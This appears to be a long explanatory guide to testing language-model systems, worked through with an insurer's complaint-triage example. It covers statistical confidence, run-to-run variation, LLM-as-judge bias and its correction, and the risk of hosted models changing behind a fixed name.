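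The insurer might require the system to catch at least 85% of urgent letters, flag no more than 1,500 letters a month and miss none of the test letters that mention a risk to life. System A would pass if it met the last condition, but with only 200 urgent letters, its 90% could be off by several points by chance. Makinson and colleagues, by contrast, judged their F1 score of 0.76 against general rules of thumb. Under one, a good score is 0.8 to 0.9, and under another it is anything over 0.7. Such rules don't reflect how much harm an error does in a particular task.

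### Testing the whole system on unseen cases

The insurer should start each test from the scanned image of a letter and process it with the same software, instructions and filters it will use every day, so that the results also reflect scanning errors. Testing individual components is also useful, because a system can reach the right answer even when an intermediate step is wrong.

Changi General Hospital in Singapore found examples of this in its part of the pilot (AI Verify Foundation, 2025). A language model read reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples, extracted eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and followed a US guideline to recommend when the patient should return. The hospital wanted to know whether it could use the system widely without a person checking every summary. It already scored the summaries' quality automatically, but was unsure how reliable that score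 was.

The hospital and the testing firm SoftServe took about 100 anonymised past reports, for which medical experts had supplied the correct facts and recommendations. They scored facts and recommendations separately, using ordinary code instead of another language model. The work took around 30 hours. Some recommendations were right even though a fact was wrong, because several findings can lead to the same return date. A test of the recommendation alone would have counted these cases as successes, but the same mistake could give another patient the wrong date.

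The exercise had limits that other organisations are likely to face. The hospital changed the model's instructions so that it listed the facts in a fixed format, which made scoring easier but meant that the tested system differed slightly from the one in use. The code that applied the guideline also did not cover a few unusual cases, so the test needed correcting. The testers thought that 100 reports were too few to cover the variety of real ones, and mentioned 1,000 as the number needed to predict accuracy in practice. The accuracy figures are confidential.

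SoftServe also suspected that the hospital's instructions fitted the known reports too closely. This can happen whenever people improve a system using the cases they will test it on. The insurer therefore needs a development set for writing the instructions and a separate test set that the writers never see. All letters from one customer should go into the same set, because a second letter often repeats the first. If the team tries to fix the system by studying letters it got wrong, those letters move to the development set, and the next test needs new ones.

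### Drafted replies

Most of this work must be repeated before the same model drafts replies. Staff now decide whether to send, edit or discard each draft. A wrong promise may cost the insurer money, and an unanswered question leads to a second letter. Ordinary letters matter as much as urgent ones because all of them need a reply. Each test case must include the customer's policy and history.

The largest change is to the reference answer. Two good complaint handlers would write different replies to the same letter, so comparing a draft with either one would penalise harmless differences. A scoring guide, often called a rubric, sets out what any acceptable reply must do. The insurer's guide might look like this:

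| Requirement | Scoring |
|---|---|
| Amounts and dates match the policy and the customer's record | Any error fails the draft |
| The policy supports every promise | Any unsupported promise fails the draft |
| The reply answers each complaint in the letter | Share answered |
| The reply explains how to take the complaint further | Yes or no |
| The customer could understand the reply and act on it | 0, 1 or 2 |

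The guide scores each quality separately because one cannot make up for another. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues separate accuracy, safety and usefulness because an answer can be accurate but unsafe, or accurate and safe but too complicated to use. Some facts should also count more than others. The AI Verify Foundation gives the example of a colonoscopy summary that leaves out the number of polyps. A standard score would treat this as one missing point among many, but the omission could make the whole summary worthless.

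Each requirement also needs careful wording. As the foundation points out, a common measure called faithfulness can mean either that the source supports a statement or only that the source does not contradict it. If the policy says nothing about phone calls, a draft that promises one within five days might meet the second definition but not the first. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) adds a category that a fact check would miss, advice outside the system's purpose. For example, the insurer does not want to send a draft that explains how to sue a builder, even if the explanation is correct.

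Two people should score the same drafts with the guide, and the insurer should measure their agreement as before. For comparison, it can mix in replies that staff wrote last year, without telling the scorers which are which. Scoring a draft takes far longer than marking a letter urgent or not. Most testers in the pilot used another language model for part of the scoring, and people usually checked a sample of its grades.

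### Systems that act

Suppose the insurer later allows the system to settle small complaints by itself. It looks up the policy, pays a refund of up to £50, updates the customer's record and sends a reply. The reply may be flawless even though the refund went to a closed account. Singapore AISI recommends checking the outcome of a task, the steps the system took and whether its report of what it did is true.

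For each test case, the insurer can compare its records before and after the run. The reference answer is then a list of expected changes, for example one payment of £40 to the account on file, one reply sent and one complaint closed. Any other change is a side effect and counts as an error, even if the customer is satisfied. If the system also cancelled the customer's direct debit, a test that checked only for the refund would not detect it.

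How strictly a test should judge the steps depends on the task. Singapore AISI advises checking the exact sequence where a system must follow a set procedure, but only milestones where several routes are acceptable. The insurer would require an identity check before any payment, but would let the system read the policy and the customer's history in either order. Singapore AISI also recommends giving credit for partly completed tasks. Partial credit helps find faults, but it can mislead if it counts towards a pass mark, because a complaint closed without a refund could score higher than one left untouched, despite being worse.

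Such tests need a copy of the insurer's software that is cut off from real accounts but behaves like the real software, including when it fails. If the payment service does not respond, a system that simply tries again may pay twice. Experience with such tests is still limited, and only three of the 17 applications in Singapore's pilot used a language model to direct several steps. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes the permanent programme that followed in July 2025. The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* lists an accounting application with autonomous agents among the programme's tests.

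### From the test to full use

Passing the test shows only that a system can handle last year's letters. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues describe silent shadow trials, pilots and staged releases as steps before general use. Each step can reveal problems that the previous one could not.

In a shadow run, the system scores letters as they arrive, but the staff who handle them do not see the scores. This tests the system on current letters and under working conditions, such as a new scanner or the rush after a bank holiday. It also tests the connection to the provider; five of the 17 organisations in Singapore's pilot had problems with access to an application's interface or with its speed. The clerks still sort the letters as usual, so the insurer can study the ones on which they and the system disagree. The insurer should decide beforehand what happens if the system flags a letter about a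 suicidal customer that a clerk has left in the queue. Having a separate reader check such letters every day and act on them makes the experiment less pure, but it avoids leaving the customer waiting.

A shadow run can test drafted replies by comparing them with what staff wrote themselves. It works less well for a system that takes actions, because each step depends on the result of the one before. For example, if the system cannot make a real payment during the test, somebody has to simulate the bank's response.

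To learn what staff do with the scores, which a shadow run cannot show, the insurer needs a limited release in which the scores affect, say, a randomly chosen tenth of the letters. It can then compare how long urgent letters wait in that group and in the rest, since that wait is what it wanted to improve. It may find that the same-day team ignores the flags after a week of false alarms, or that clerks read the unflagged letters less carefully. The first weeks may not be typical, because people need time to learn a new tool.

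Some effects appear only at full scale. The same-day team receives all 1,400 flagged letters a month instead of 140. Customers and claims companies may learn which phrases get a letter read quickly. The insurer also loses its comparison group, unless it keeps a small share of letters outside the system.

The UK government has released Consult slowly. In September 2026, eighteen months after the Scottish evaluation, the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* still described tests on a small number of live consultations, with a wider release planned for 2027. An organisation can also limit a release by type of case. The Independent Water Commission (2025) used Consult for answers that followed its questionnaire, but had policy experts read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and campaign groups one by one.

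## How far can the test score be trusted?

System A caught 180 of the 200 urgent letters in the insurer's test, or 90%, against a pass mark of 85%. But a different 200 letters would probably have given a slightly different score, and so might the same 200 if the test were repeated on another day. If a language model marked the drafted replies, its mistakes affect their score too.

### Sampling error

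Statisticians express the effect of chance in the choice of cases as a 95% confidence interval. If the insurer repeated the test many times with new random letters, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a share such as recall, Wilson's formula works well even when the sample is small or the share is close to 100%:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share in the test, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For System A the interval runs from 85% to 93%, so its lower end just reaches the pass mark. The insurer should decide before the test whether the score or the lower end of the interval has to reach the mark. A system whose true rate of catching urgent letters is exactly 85% would pass about half the time if the rule uses the score, but rarely if it uses the lower end.

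Suppose the insurer improves its instructions and tests the new version on 300 fresh urgent letters. The system catches 285, or 95%, and the interval runs from about 92% to 97%. In a month with 500 urgent letters, the system might therefore miss about 15 to 40. Halving the width of the interval would take roughly four times as many letters.

Finding the urgent letters takes the most work. Only 5% of letters are urgent, so a random sample needs about 6,000 letters to contain 300 urgent ones. The reference answers require two readers, who would each need 100 hours at a minute a letter. Taking urgent letters only from the clerks' pile would save most of that work, but it would introduce a bias that the interval does not include, because the interval covers only random sampling error.

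If the insurer does pay for the 6,000, it can see how the system handles the letters that the clerks missed. Suppose the clerks had found 240 of the 300, and the system catches 235 of these. It also catches 50 of the other 60, or 83%, with an interval from 72% to 91%. The insurer wanted the system mainly for those 60 letters, but its estimate for them is the least certain. Published results for small groups are often even less certain. One figure in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) is based on 13 of 16 cases, with an interval from 57% to 93%.

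A test with no failures still leaves some doubt. If a system failed in 1% of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 cases without a failure still allow a true failure rate of up to about 1%. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the true failure rate after n cases without a failure is about 3/n. If the test included 30 letters that mention a risk to life, a perfect result on them would still be compatible with missing one in ten. To show that fewer than one draft in 1,000 contains an unsupported promise, the insurer would need about 3,000 drafts without one.

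The right interval also depends on what the score is meant to describe. In February 2026 NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3). NIST's announcement, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The insurer wants to know about next month's letters, so it needs generalized accuracy, which has the wider interval. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

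NIST also demonstrates a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, which uses all the results to jointly estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. With data from 22 models on three benchmarks, it gave similar scores to a simple average but narrower intervals, though it requires more assumptions. The difficulty estimates can also expose faulty questions. An insurer that compares three candidates probably does not need this method, but it can easily look for faulty questions by checking the reference answer for any letter that all three get wrong.

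### Different answers to the same letter

A language model usually produces text by choosing each small piece at random, according to a set of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it departs from the most likely piece. At zero it always takes the most likely one, but the output can still vary. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) explains that providers process many customers' requests in batches, that the other requests in a batch slightly affect the calculation, and that successive requests may run on different hardware. According to *GYROval* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs. With special software all 1,000 were identical, but the software reduces the amount of work a computer can do in a given time by about a third, and hosted services do not currently guarantee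 identical outputs.

Setting the temperature to zero for the test is not a good remedy. If a model would flag one letter in 60% of runs and another in 40%, a temperature of zero tends to make it flag the first letter every time and the second letter never. The doubt about both letters remains, but repeated runs no longer show it. Some models also do not let customers change the temperature. The insurer should test with the settings it will use every day.

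A model's total score can stay about the same between runs while many of its individual decisions change. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes a task much like the insurer's, in which GPT-5.4 decided which of 1,131 research records to keep for a review. Two runs under the same conditions kept 261 and 262 of the 316 relevant records, a recall of about 83%. But they disagreed on 94 records, 29 of them relevant. Keeping every record that either run selected would have raised recall to 87% and the number of records to read from about 500 to 548. The insurer could do the same by scoring each letter twice and flagging it if either score is high.

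Running the test several times also makes the average more precise. Calculated from the figures for the 316 relevant records, about a third of the variance came from differences between runs and the rest from differences between records, so reruns can remove at most a third of it. Adding new letters helps more, but somebody has to read them, while a rerun costs only the provider's fee.

Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, recommend treating a single answer as one draw from a distribution. The tester fixes the instructions and settings, sends the same request many times, each time in a new conversation, and counts the outcomes. This method works with a hosted model because it needs only the outputs, but nobody outside the provider can verify that the runs are independent.

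### Succeeding on average and succeeding every time

An average score can be misleading for a system that acts by itself, such as the one that pays small refunds. A system that handles 90% of test complaints correctly might always succeed on nine kinds of complaint and always fail on the tenth, in which case the insurer could send the tenth kind to a person. Or it might have a 90% chance of success on every complaint. Its chance of handling the same complaint correctly in all of four independent runs would then be 0.9⁴, or 66%, and the insurer would have no rule for choosing which complaints to withhold from it.

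*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference with a consistency score. If pₜ is the share of runs in which the system succeeds at task t, the score is the average of (2pₜ − 1)² over all tasks. The first system in the example scores 1 and the second 0.64, although both are right 90% of the time. The researchers ran 15 models five times on each task in two sets, one for a general assistant and one for a customer-service agent that changes bookings and issues refunds. All the models had low consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over two years of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, though reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks.

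Models have advanced since then, and the evidence is mixed. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested how well models find the causes of software failures, and found that a stronger model's main advantage was consistency. The weaker model scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three passes with the same agent software, so a comparison based on one pass could easily have given the wrong winner. The stronger model's passes differed by at most 4.5 points. The weaker model solved about a third of cases in some passes but not all, compared with 7 or 8% for the stronger model.

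Real systems usually lie between the two extremes. *GardenBench* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. If the agent had had the same 60% chance on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on only 1.7% of them. So it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others, which is useful to know before deciding what to automate.

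Variation is harder to measure when the output is a summary. Suppose a manager asks the hosted model for the five most common causes of complaint this month. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, put questions like this to eight models, up to ten times each, with the same 100 customer messages. They measured how much the lists differed:

1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of themes in two answers, and M is the number of themes that appear in both. The steadiest model, Claude Fable 5, averaged 0.62, which means that two lists of five themes shared about two. Some of the difference between lists is a matter of wording. In a later test of the same model, the figure was 0.55 under the main rule for matching themes, 0.36 under a looser rule and 0.81 under a stricter one.

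Bagal and colleagues then tested their own system, which assigns each message to a fixed list of categories before anyone asks a question. With the same model and 1,000 messages, the difference between answers fell from 0.77 to 0.10. They note that this shows stability, not accuracy, since a system can repeat the same wrong answer. An insurer that wants to compare complaints from month to month would still benefit from fixing its categories first.

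### Related cases

Wilson's formula assumes that each letter is a separate piece of evidence. But the 300 urgent letters might include dozens about one flood, or several from the same customer. If the system misreads one letter about a flooded cellar, it will probably misread the next, so the second letter adds little evidence.

A simple formula shows the size of the effect. If the letters fall into groups of m, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, the useful number of letters is:

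n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 300 letters in groups of five and a ρ of 0.3, the test is only as precise as one with about 136 independent letters. The interval around 95% widens from 92–97% to about 90–98%. The insurer can estimate the effect of the grouping from the test results by calculating clustered standard errors, so it does not need to guess ρ. Miller recommended this for language-model tests in 2024, and *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering on Korean policy reports, follows the advice.

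Invented cases are especially prone to this problem. The 960 cases in the triage test of ChatGPT Health, for example, came from only 60 medical situations. Likewise, if the insurer has a language model rewrite ten real letters thirty times each, the result is much closer to ten cases than to 300.

### Grading by another model

Scoring 2,000 drafted replies by hand would take the insurer's staff weeks. A language model can score them instead, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. The insurer gives the grader model a customer's letter, the policy, the draft and one requirement from the scoring guide, such as "the policy supports every promise". The grader answers pass or fail, but it can also give marks on a scale or choose the better of two drafts.

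*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, lists known biases in graders, including a preference for the first of two answers, for longer answers, for fluent text with weak reasoning and for the output of related models. Testers can reduce these biases by shuffling the order of the answers, hiding which model wrote each one, controlling length and repeating the grading. Repetition also helps because graders vary from run to run. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two older models changed about 14% of their verdicts when asked again to compare the same answers. Their verdicts never changed on about a third of the questions, but were close to random on the least consistent ones. In a small check reported in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a newer grader agreed with itself on 71 of 82 items.

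A grader's consistent bias remains when the grading is repeated or when graders with the same bias are added. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compared how medical specialists and leading models ranked several AI tools. The models mostly agreed with the specialists on which tool was best but not on the order of the rest. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and −1 the reverse, agreement with the specialists was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. For a jury of models, it was −0.07.

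### How well graders agree with experts

Results on specialised tasks range from excellent to useless, depending largely on how precise the question is. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports that a small grader, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed with trained annotators on 95.4% of 3,864 narrow scoring items. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a grader sorted answers to surgical patients' questions into four clearly defined categories and matched physicians using the same written definitions 93.1% of the time (kappa 0.85).

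Agreement is lower when the grader has to use more judgement. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.65 between the grader and experts on open answers to Polish medical exam questions. The experts focused on medically important errors, while the grader relied more on similarity to the reference answer. The insurer's grader could make the same mistake by marking down a correct reply because it doesn't sound like the standard letter.

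A single grader can also be good at one criterion and poor at another. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compared a model's grades for answers about eye problems with those of a senior ophthalmologist and a trainee. The table gives kappa for each criterion.

| Criterion | Grader and senior doctor | Trainee and senior doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Empathy | 0.79 | 0.65 |
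| Completeness | 0.44 | 0.57 |

The grader beat the trainee on accuracy and empathy but not on completeness, perhaps because omissions are harder to notice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites another study, in which the best of five graders reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and concludes that each criterion needs its own check.

The second column of figures also matters because how well people agree with each other limits how well a model can be expected to agree with them. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) puts agreement on complex questions, such as diagnosis and safety, at 0.47 to 0.71, while physicians agreed with each other only at 0.57 to 0.73.

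The least encouraging results come from a German university hospital. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six graders with published weights against clinical experts. When the researchers swapped the order of two discharge summaries, the graders reversed 17% to 34% of their choices, and every grader favoured summaries written by a model. The graders found between 13% and 90% of the harmful errors in letters to patients, depending on the model and its instructions. The grader that found the most agreed least with the experts overall. In a case study, replacing the experts with a grader changed 57.2% of the ratings on a scale and 41.7% of the winners in paired comparisons.

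Stronger models were available, and the texts were in German, so the percentages may not hold for the insurer. The spread between graders is more informative, because nobody could have predicted from general quality alone which one would find 13% of the errors and which 90%.

The insurer therefore has to check its grader on its own drafts. Staff grade a random sample without seeing the grader's verdicts. For each requirement, the insurer then calculates the share of acceptable drafts that the grader passes and the share of unacceptable ones. Suppose staff grade 200 drafts on one requirement and find 160 acceptable. The grader passes 144 of these, or 90%, and 8 of the 40 unacceptable ones, or 20%. The second figure is imprecise because the sample is small, with a confidence interval from about 10% to 35%.

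### Correcting the pass rate

Now the grader marks 2,000 further drafts and passes 76% of them. That is not the share of acceptable drafts, because the grader rejects some good ones and lets some bad ones through. If θ is the true share, the reported share p is:

p = 0.9θ + 0.2(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (p − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.56 / 0.7 = 0.80

So 80% of the drafts are acceptable. In general, the share of acceptable drafts is (p − b) / (a − b), where p is the share of all drafts that pass, a is the share of acceptable drafts that pass, and b is the share of unacceptable drafts that pass. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction, which Rogan and Gladen devised in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests.

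Here the uncorrected figure was too low, but with a worse system it would have been too high. If only 40% of the drafts were acceptable, this grader would pass 48%. Its two kinds of error cancel out when 67% of the drafts are acceptable, so it understates quality above that rate and overstates it below. The grader also shrinks differences, so a real improvement of ten points shows up as seven.

The correction makes the score less precise. The interval must allow for chance in the 2,000 automated grades and in the two error rates, and dividing by 0.7 enlarges both. In the example, the corrected 80% has a margin of about 7 points either way. If the insurer had used only the 200 human grades, the margin would have been 5.5 points. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on real data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human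 grades alone. On an easier benchmark, even a small grader was accurate enough to do so.

### Prediction-powered inference

A different calculation makes better use of the same grades. Prediction-powered inference starts from the human average and adjusts it with the automated grades:

θ = H + λ(G − g)

H is the share of the 200 sampled drafts that the staff accepted. G is the share of the other 2,000 drafts that the grader passed, and g is the share of the 200 that it passed. If the grader passes a smaller share of the large set than of the sample, the sampled drafts were probably slightly better than average, and the formula lowers the estimate. The weight λ determines how much the grader's results affect the estimate. At 0 the insurer ignores the grader, and at 1 it takes G and adds the difference between the staff's and the grader's rates in the sample, H − g. In the example H is 80%,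 and G and g are both 76%, so the estimate stays at 80% and only its precision changes.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give formulas for the variance of each method. Applied to the insurer's 200 human grades and 2,000 automated ones, they produce these 95% margins:

| Method | Margin around 80% |
|---|---|
| Human grades only | ±5.5 points |
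| Correction for the grader's error rates | ±6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±5.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ (0.56) | ±4.3 points |

With the best weight on the automated grades, 200 human grades give as precise an estimate as about 330 would alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) derives a rule for comparing two systems, which also holds for a single pass rate. When automated grades are plentiful, the share of human grading they save is about the square of the correlation between human and automated scores. The insurer's grader has a correlation of 0.66, so it could save up to 43%. A correlation of 0.3 would save only 9%, which may not justify setting up a grader.

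Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the error-rate correction in large samples, but Lee and colleagues still prefer the correction when the human-graded drafts may not resemble the current ones. If staff graded their sample in spring and the drafts have become worse since, prediction-powered inference gives a biased answer. The correction stays valid as long as the grader still passes 90% of acceptable drafts and 20% of unacceptable ones. An insurer that can draw a new random sample from the drafts it wants to assess can use prediction-powered inference without this bias.

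A grader's error rates can change, however, particularly when a different model writes the drafts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a grader by J, the share of acceptable answers it passes minus the share of unacceptable answers it passes. A grader that guessed would have a J of 0, and the insurer's grader has a J of 0.7. On a set of biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers but 0.09 for another's. In one comparison on such questions, applying the same correction to both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. If the insurer switches to a new drafting model, staff should grade some of its drafts before anyone uses the old error rates.

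None of these methods helps much with rare, serious errors. Suppose 10 of 1,000 drafts contain an unsupported promise. At the same error rates as before, the grader would fail 8 of those 10, along with 99 of the 990 sound drafts. Staff could then find most of the bad drafts by reading 107 instead of 1,000. To estimate how many the grader missed, they would also have to read a random sample of the drafts that passed. If they read 300 and found no unsupported promises, they could conclude only, by the rule of three, that fewer than about 1% of the passed drafts contain one.

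## Does a hosted model stay the same after it has been tested?

The insurer's system caught 95% of the urgent letters in its second test. That result applies to next month's letters only if the system has not changed since the test. The insurer controls its scanning software, instructions and threshold, but the provider controls everything that happens between receiving a request and returning a score, and it can alter much of this without changing the model's name.

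### What can change behind the same name

The weights are the most obvious thing a provider can change. It can adjust them by fine-tuning, which is further training that is much cheaper than the long first stage and that it can repeat. It can also store the same weights as less precise numbers. This makes the model cheaper to run but slightly alters its calculations, so a letter close to the threshold may end up on the other side. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) looked at seven companies that host other developers' models and found that only one, Together AI, discloses how precisely it stores the weights.

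A provider can also change the software around a model without changing the model's weights. Serving software turns the model's probabilities into text, a router assigns requests to machines, and filters block inputs or outputs that the provider considers unsafe. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, runs OpenAI's models with a content filter that OpenAI's own interface does not apply, so the same model can behave differently on the two services. A stricter filter could block some of the insurer's most urgent letters, such as one in which a customer mentions suicide.

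Providers also write system instructions, which their own applications add to what the user types, and they choose default settings, such as how long a model reasons before it answers. The insurer writes its own instructions and can fix many settings in each request, but providers sometimes withdraw a setting. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, removed the temperature setting from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*. Requests to that version fail if they include the setting.

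### Snapshots and aliases

A deployer can protect itself against new weights by pinning its requests to a snapshot, which is one fixed version of a model, such as OpenAI's gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot. Google Cloud offers aliases for its Gemini models that always point to the latest stable version. Aliases save the deployer some maintenance, but when an alias moves, the deployer starts using a model it has never tested. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

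A model's name does not always show whether it is a snapshot or an alias. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot, because the company stopped putting dates in its model names between the two.

A model name that includes a date can still be redirected to a different version. In May 2025 Google redirected requests for a preview model named gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 to a version from 6 May. In its announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Google told developers that "no action is required". Many were furious. In a forum thread, *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, one developer complained that requests that used to take 20 seconds now took more than five minutes. Another would have preferred the old name to stop working, which would have saved hours of searching for the cause. A few replied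 that Google had always warned that previews could change. These complaints show that an update can break an application that worked the day before, but they are poor evidence that the new model was worse overall.

Google has since done the same with finished models. On 8 October 2026, it began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, eight weeks after releasing the older model for general use. An insurer that validated Gemini 3.7 Flash in September would have been using Gemini 3.8 Flash in October without changing its own software.

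Even a true snapshot keeps only part of the service unchanged. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind a model's name, but reserves the right to change the router, the safety filters and the software that picks each piece of text. It tells customers that if a stable model behaves differently, such an update is the most likely cause.

### Forced retirement

Providers also retire snapshots. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. On 30 September 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it switched the model off on 30 November. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give only about two weeks for previews. It can make exceptions for safety and legal compliance. In October 2026, it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and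 GPT-4.1. A cloud company that sells the same model may set a different retirement date. Amazon's cloud, for instance, listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it.

Pinning therefore only postpones a model change, and the insurer has to validate the new model within the notice period. It can reuse the reference answers for its letters, because whether a letter is urgent does not depend on the model, but staff have to grade a new sample of drafted replies. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models before they switch, which the insurer has to do while the old model still works. It would also be wise for the insurer to keep its test records on its own computers, because OpenAI scheduled its evaluation tools for shutdown on 30 November 2026.

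### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known example of a new version changing a model's performance on a task comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, then OpenAI's main models. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying whether 500 numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

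But all 500 numbers in that test were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) gave the same snapshots 500 numbers that were not prime. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that a number was prime, and the June version almost always answered that it was not. Neither usually did the divisions needed to check. The March version would list possible divisors and then state, without testing them, that none worked. The June version left out these steps, and its average reply shrank from 821 characters to about four. The model's default answer had changed, which looked like a collapse in ability because "prime" was the only correct answer in the original test.

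In a revised paper, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a balanced set of prime and non-prime numbers, and its accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. A model that always answered "not prime" would score about the same as the June version. The March score is too high for pure guessing, probably in part because of the choice of numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a divisor below 30, which removes about 95% of the non-primes in that range, including all the even ones. The revised set included these numbers, and a model can recognise the even ones from their last digit. The March version may therefore have had some skill with easy numbers that the June version no longer used.

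Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular request). Fine-tuning can greatly change behaviour while leaving capability much the same. They saw no evidence in the original study that GPT-4 had lost any capability, but they add that this is little comfort to someone whose product has stopped working.

In another test, Chen and colleagues gave 50 easy programming problems to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and told each to return only code. The share of answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Once the researchers removed everything that was not code, 52% of the March answers and 70% of the June answers passed. The June version wrote better programs, but an application that ran its answers directly would have failed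 on nine out of ten of these problems. The insurer's software could fail in a similar way if it expected a score such as 0.8 and a new version wrote "8 out of 10".

Many individual answers can change even when the average barely does, as with repeated runs of one model. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. An update can change far more answers than rerunning the same snapshot does. On a set of opinion questions, two runs of the same GPT-3.5 snapshot disagreed on 3% to 7% of answers, while the March and June snapshots disagreed on 27%.

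All these comparisons were between dated snapshots. A customer who had pinned the March version would have seen no change until OpenAI retired it, while one who used an alias would have had to adapt to the new behaviour immediately.

### Faults that the provider's own tests missed

Pinning would not have helped Anthropic's customers in August 2025, because the faults described in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* were in the software and machines that run its models. From 5 August, the router sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts, where the answers were worse. A routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic made the error more common from 29 August, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some customers were affected far more than others.

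A faulty setting introduced on 25 August occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The remaining fault involved numerical precision. Two parts of the calculation used numbers of different precision and could give different results for which piece of text was most likely to come next. When that happened, the software sometimes dropped the most likely piece. Anthropic had worked around this problem in December 2024. In August it removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause, which exposed another error with a similar effect. This error depended on details such as how many requests a machine was handling at once, so the same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

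Customers began to complain about the decline in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from the usual ones, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations, and promised to test continuously on the systems that customers use.

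The insurer's own test could easily have missed the routing fault too. Suppose the system normally caught 95% of urgent letters, but only 80% of those sent to the wrong servers. With 0.8% of letters misrouted, overall recall would fall by about 0.1 percentage points. Even with 16% misrouted, it would fall by 2.4 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance in a test with 300 urgent letters.

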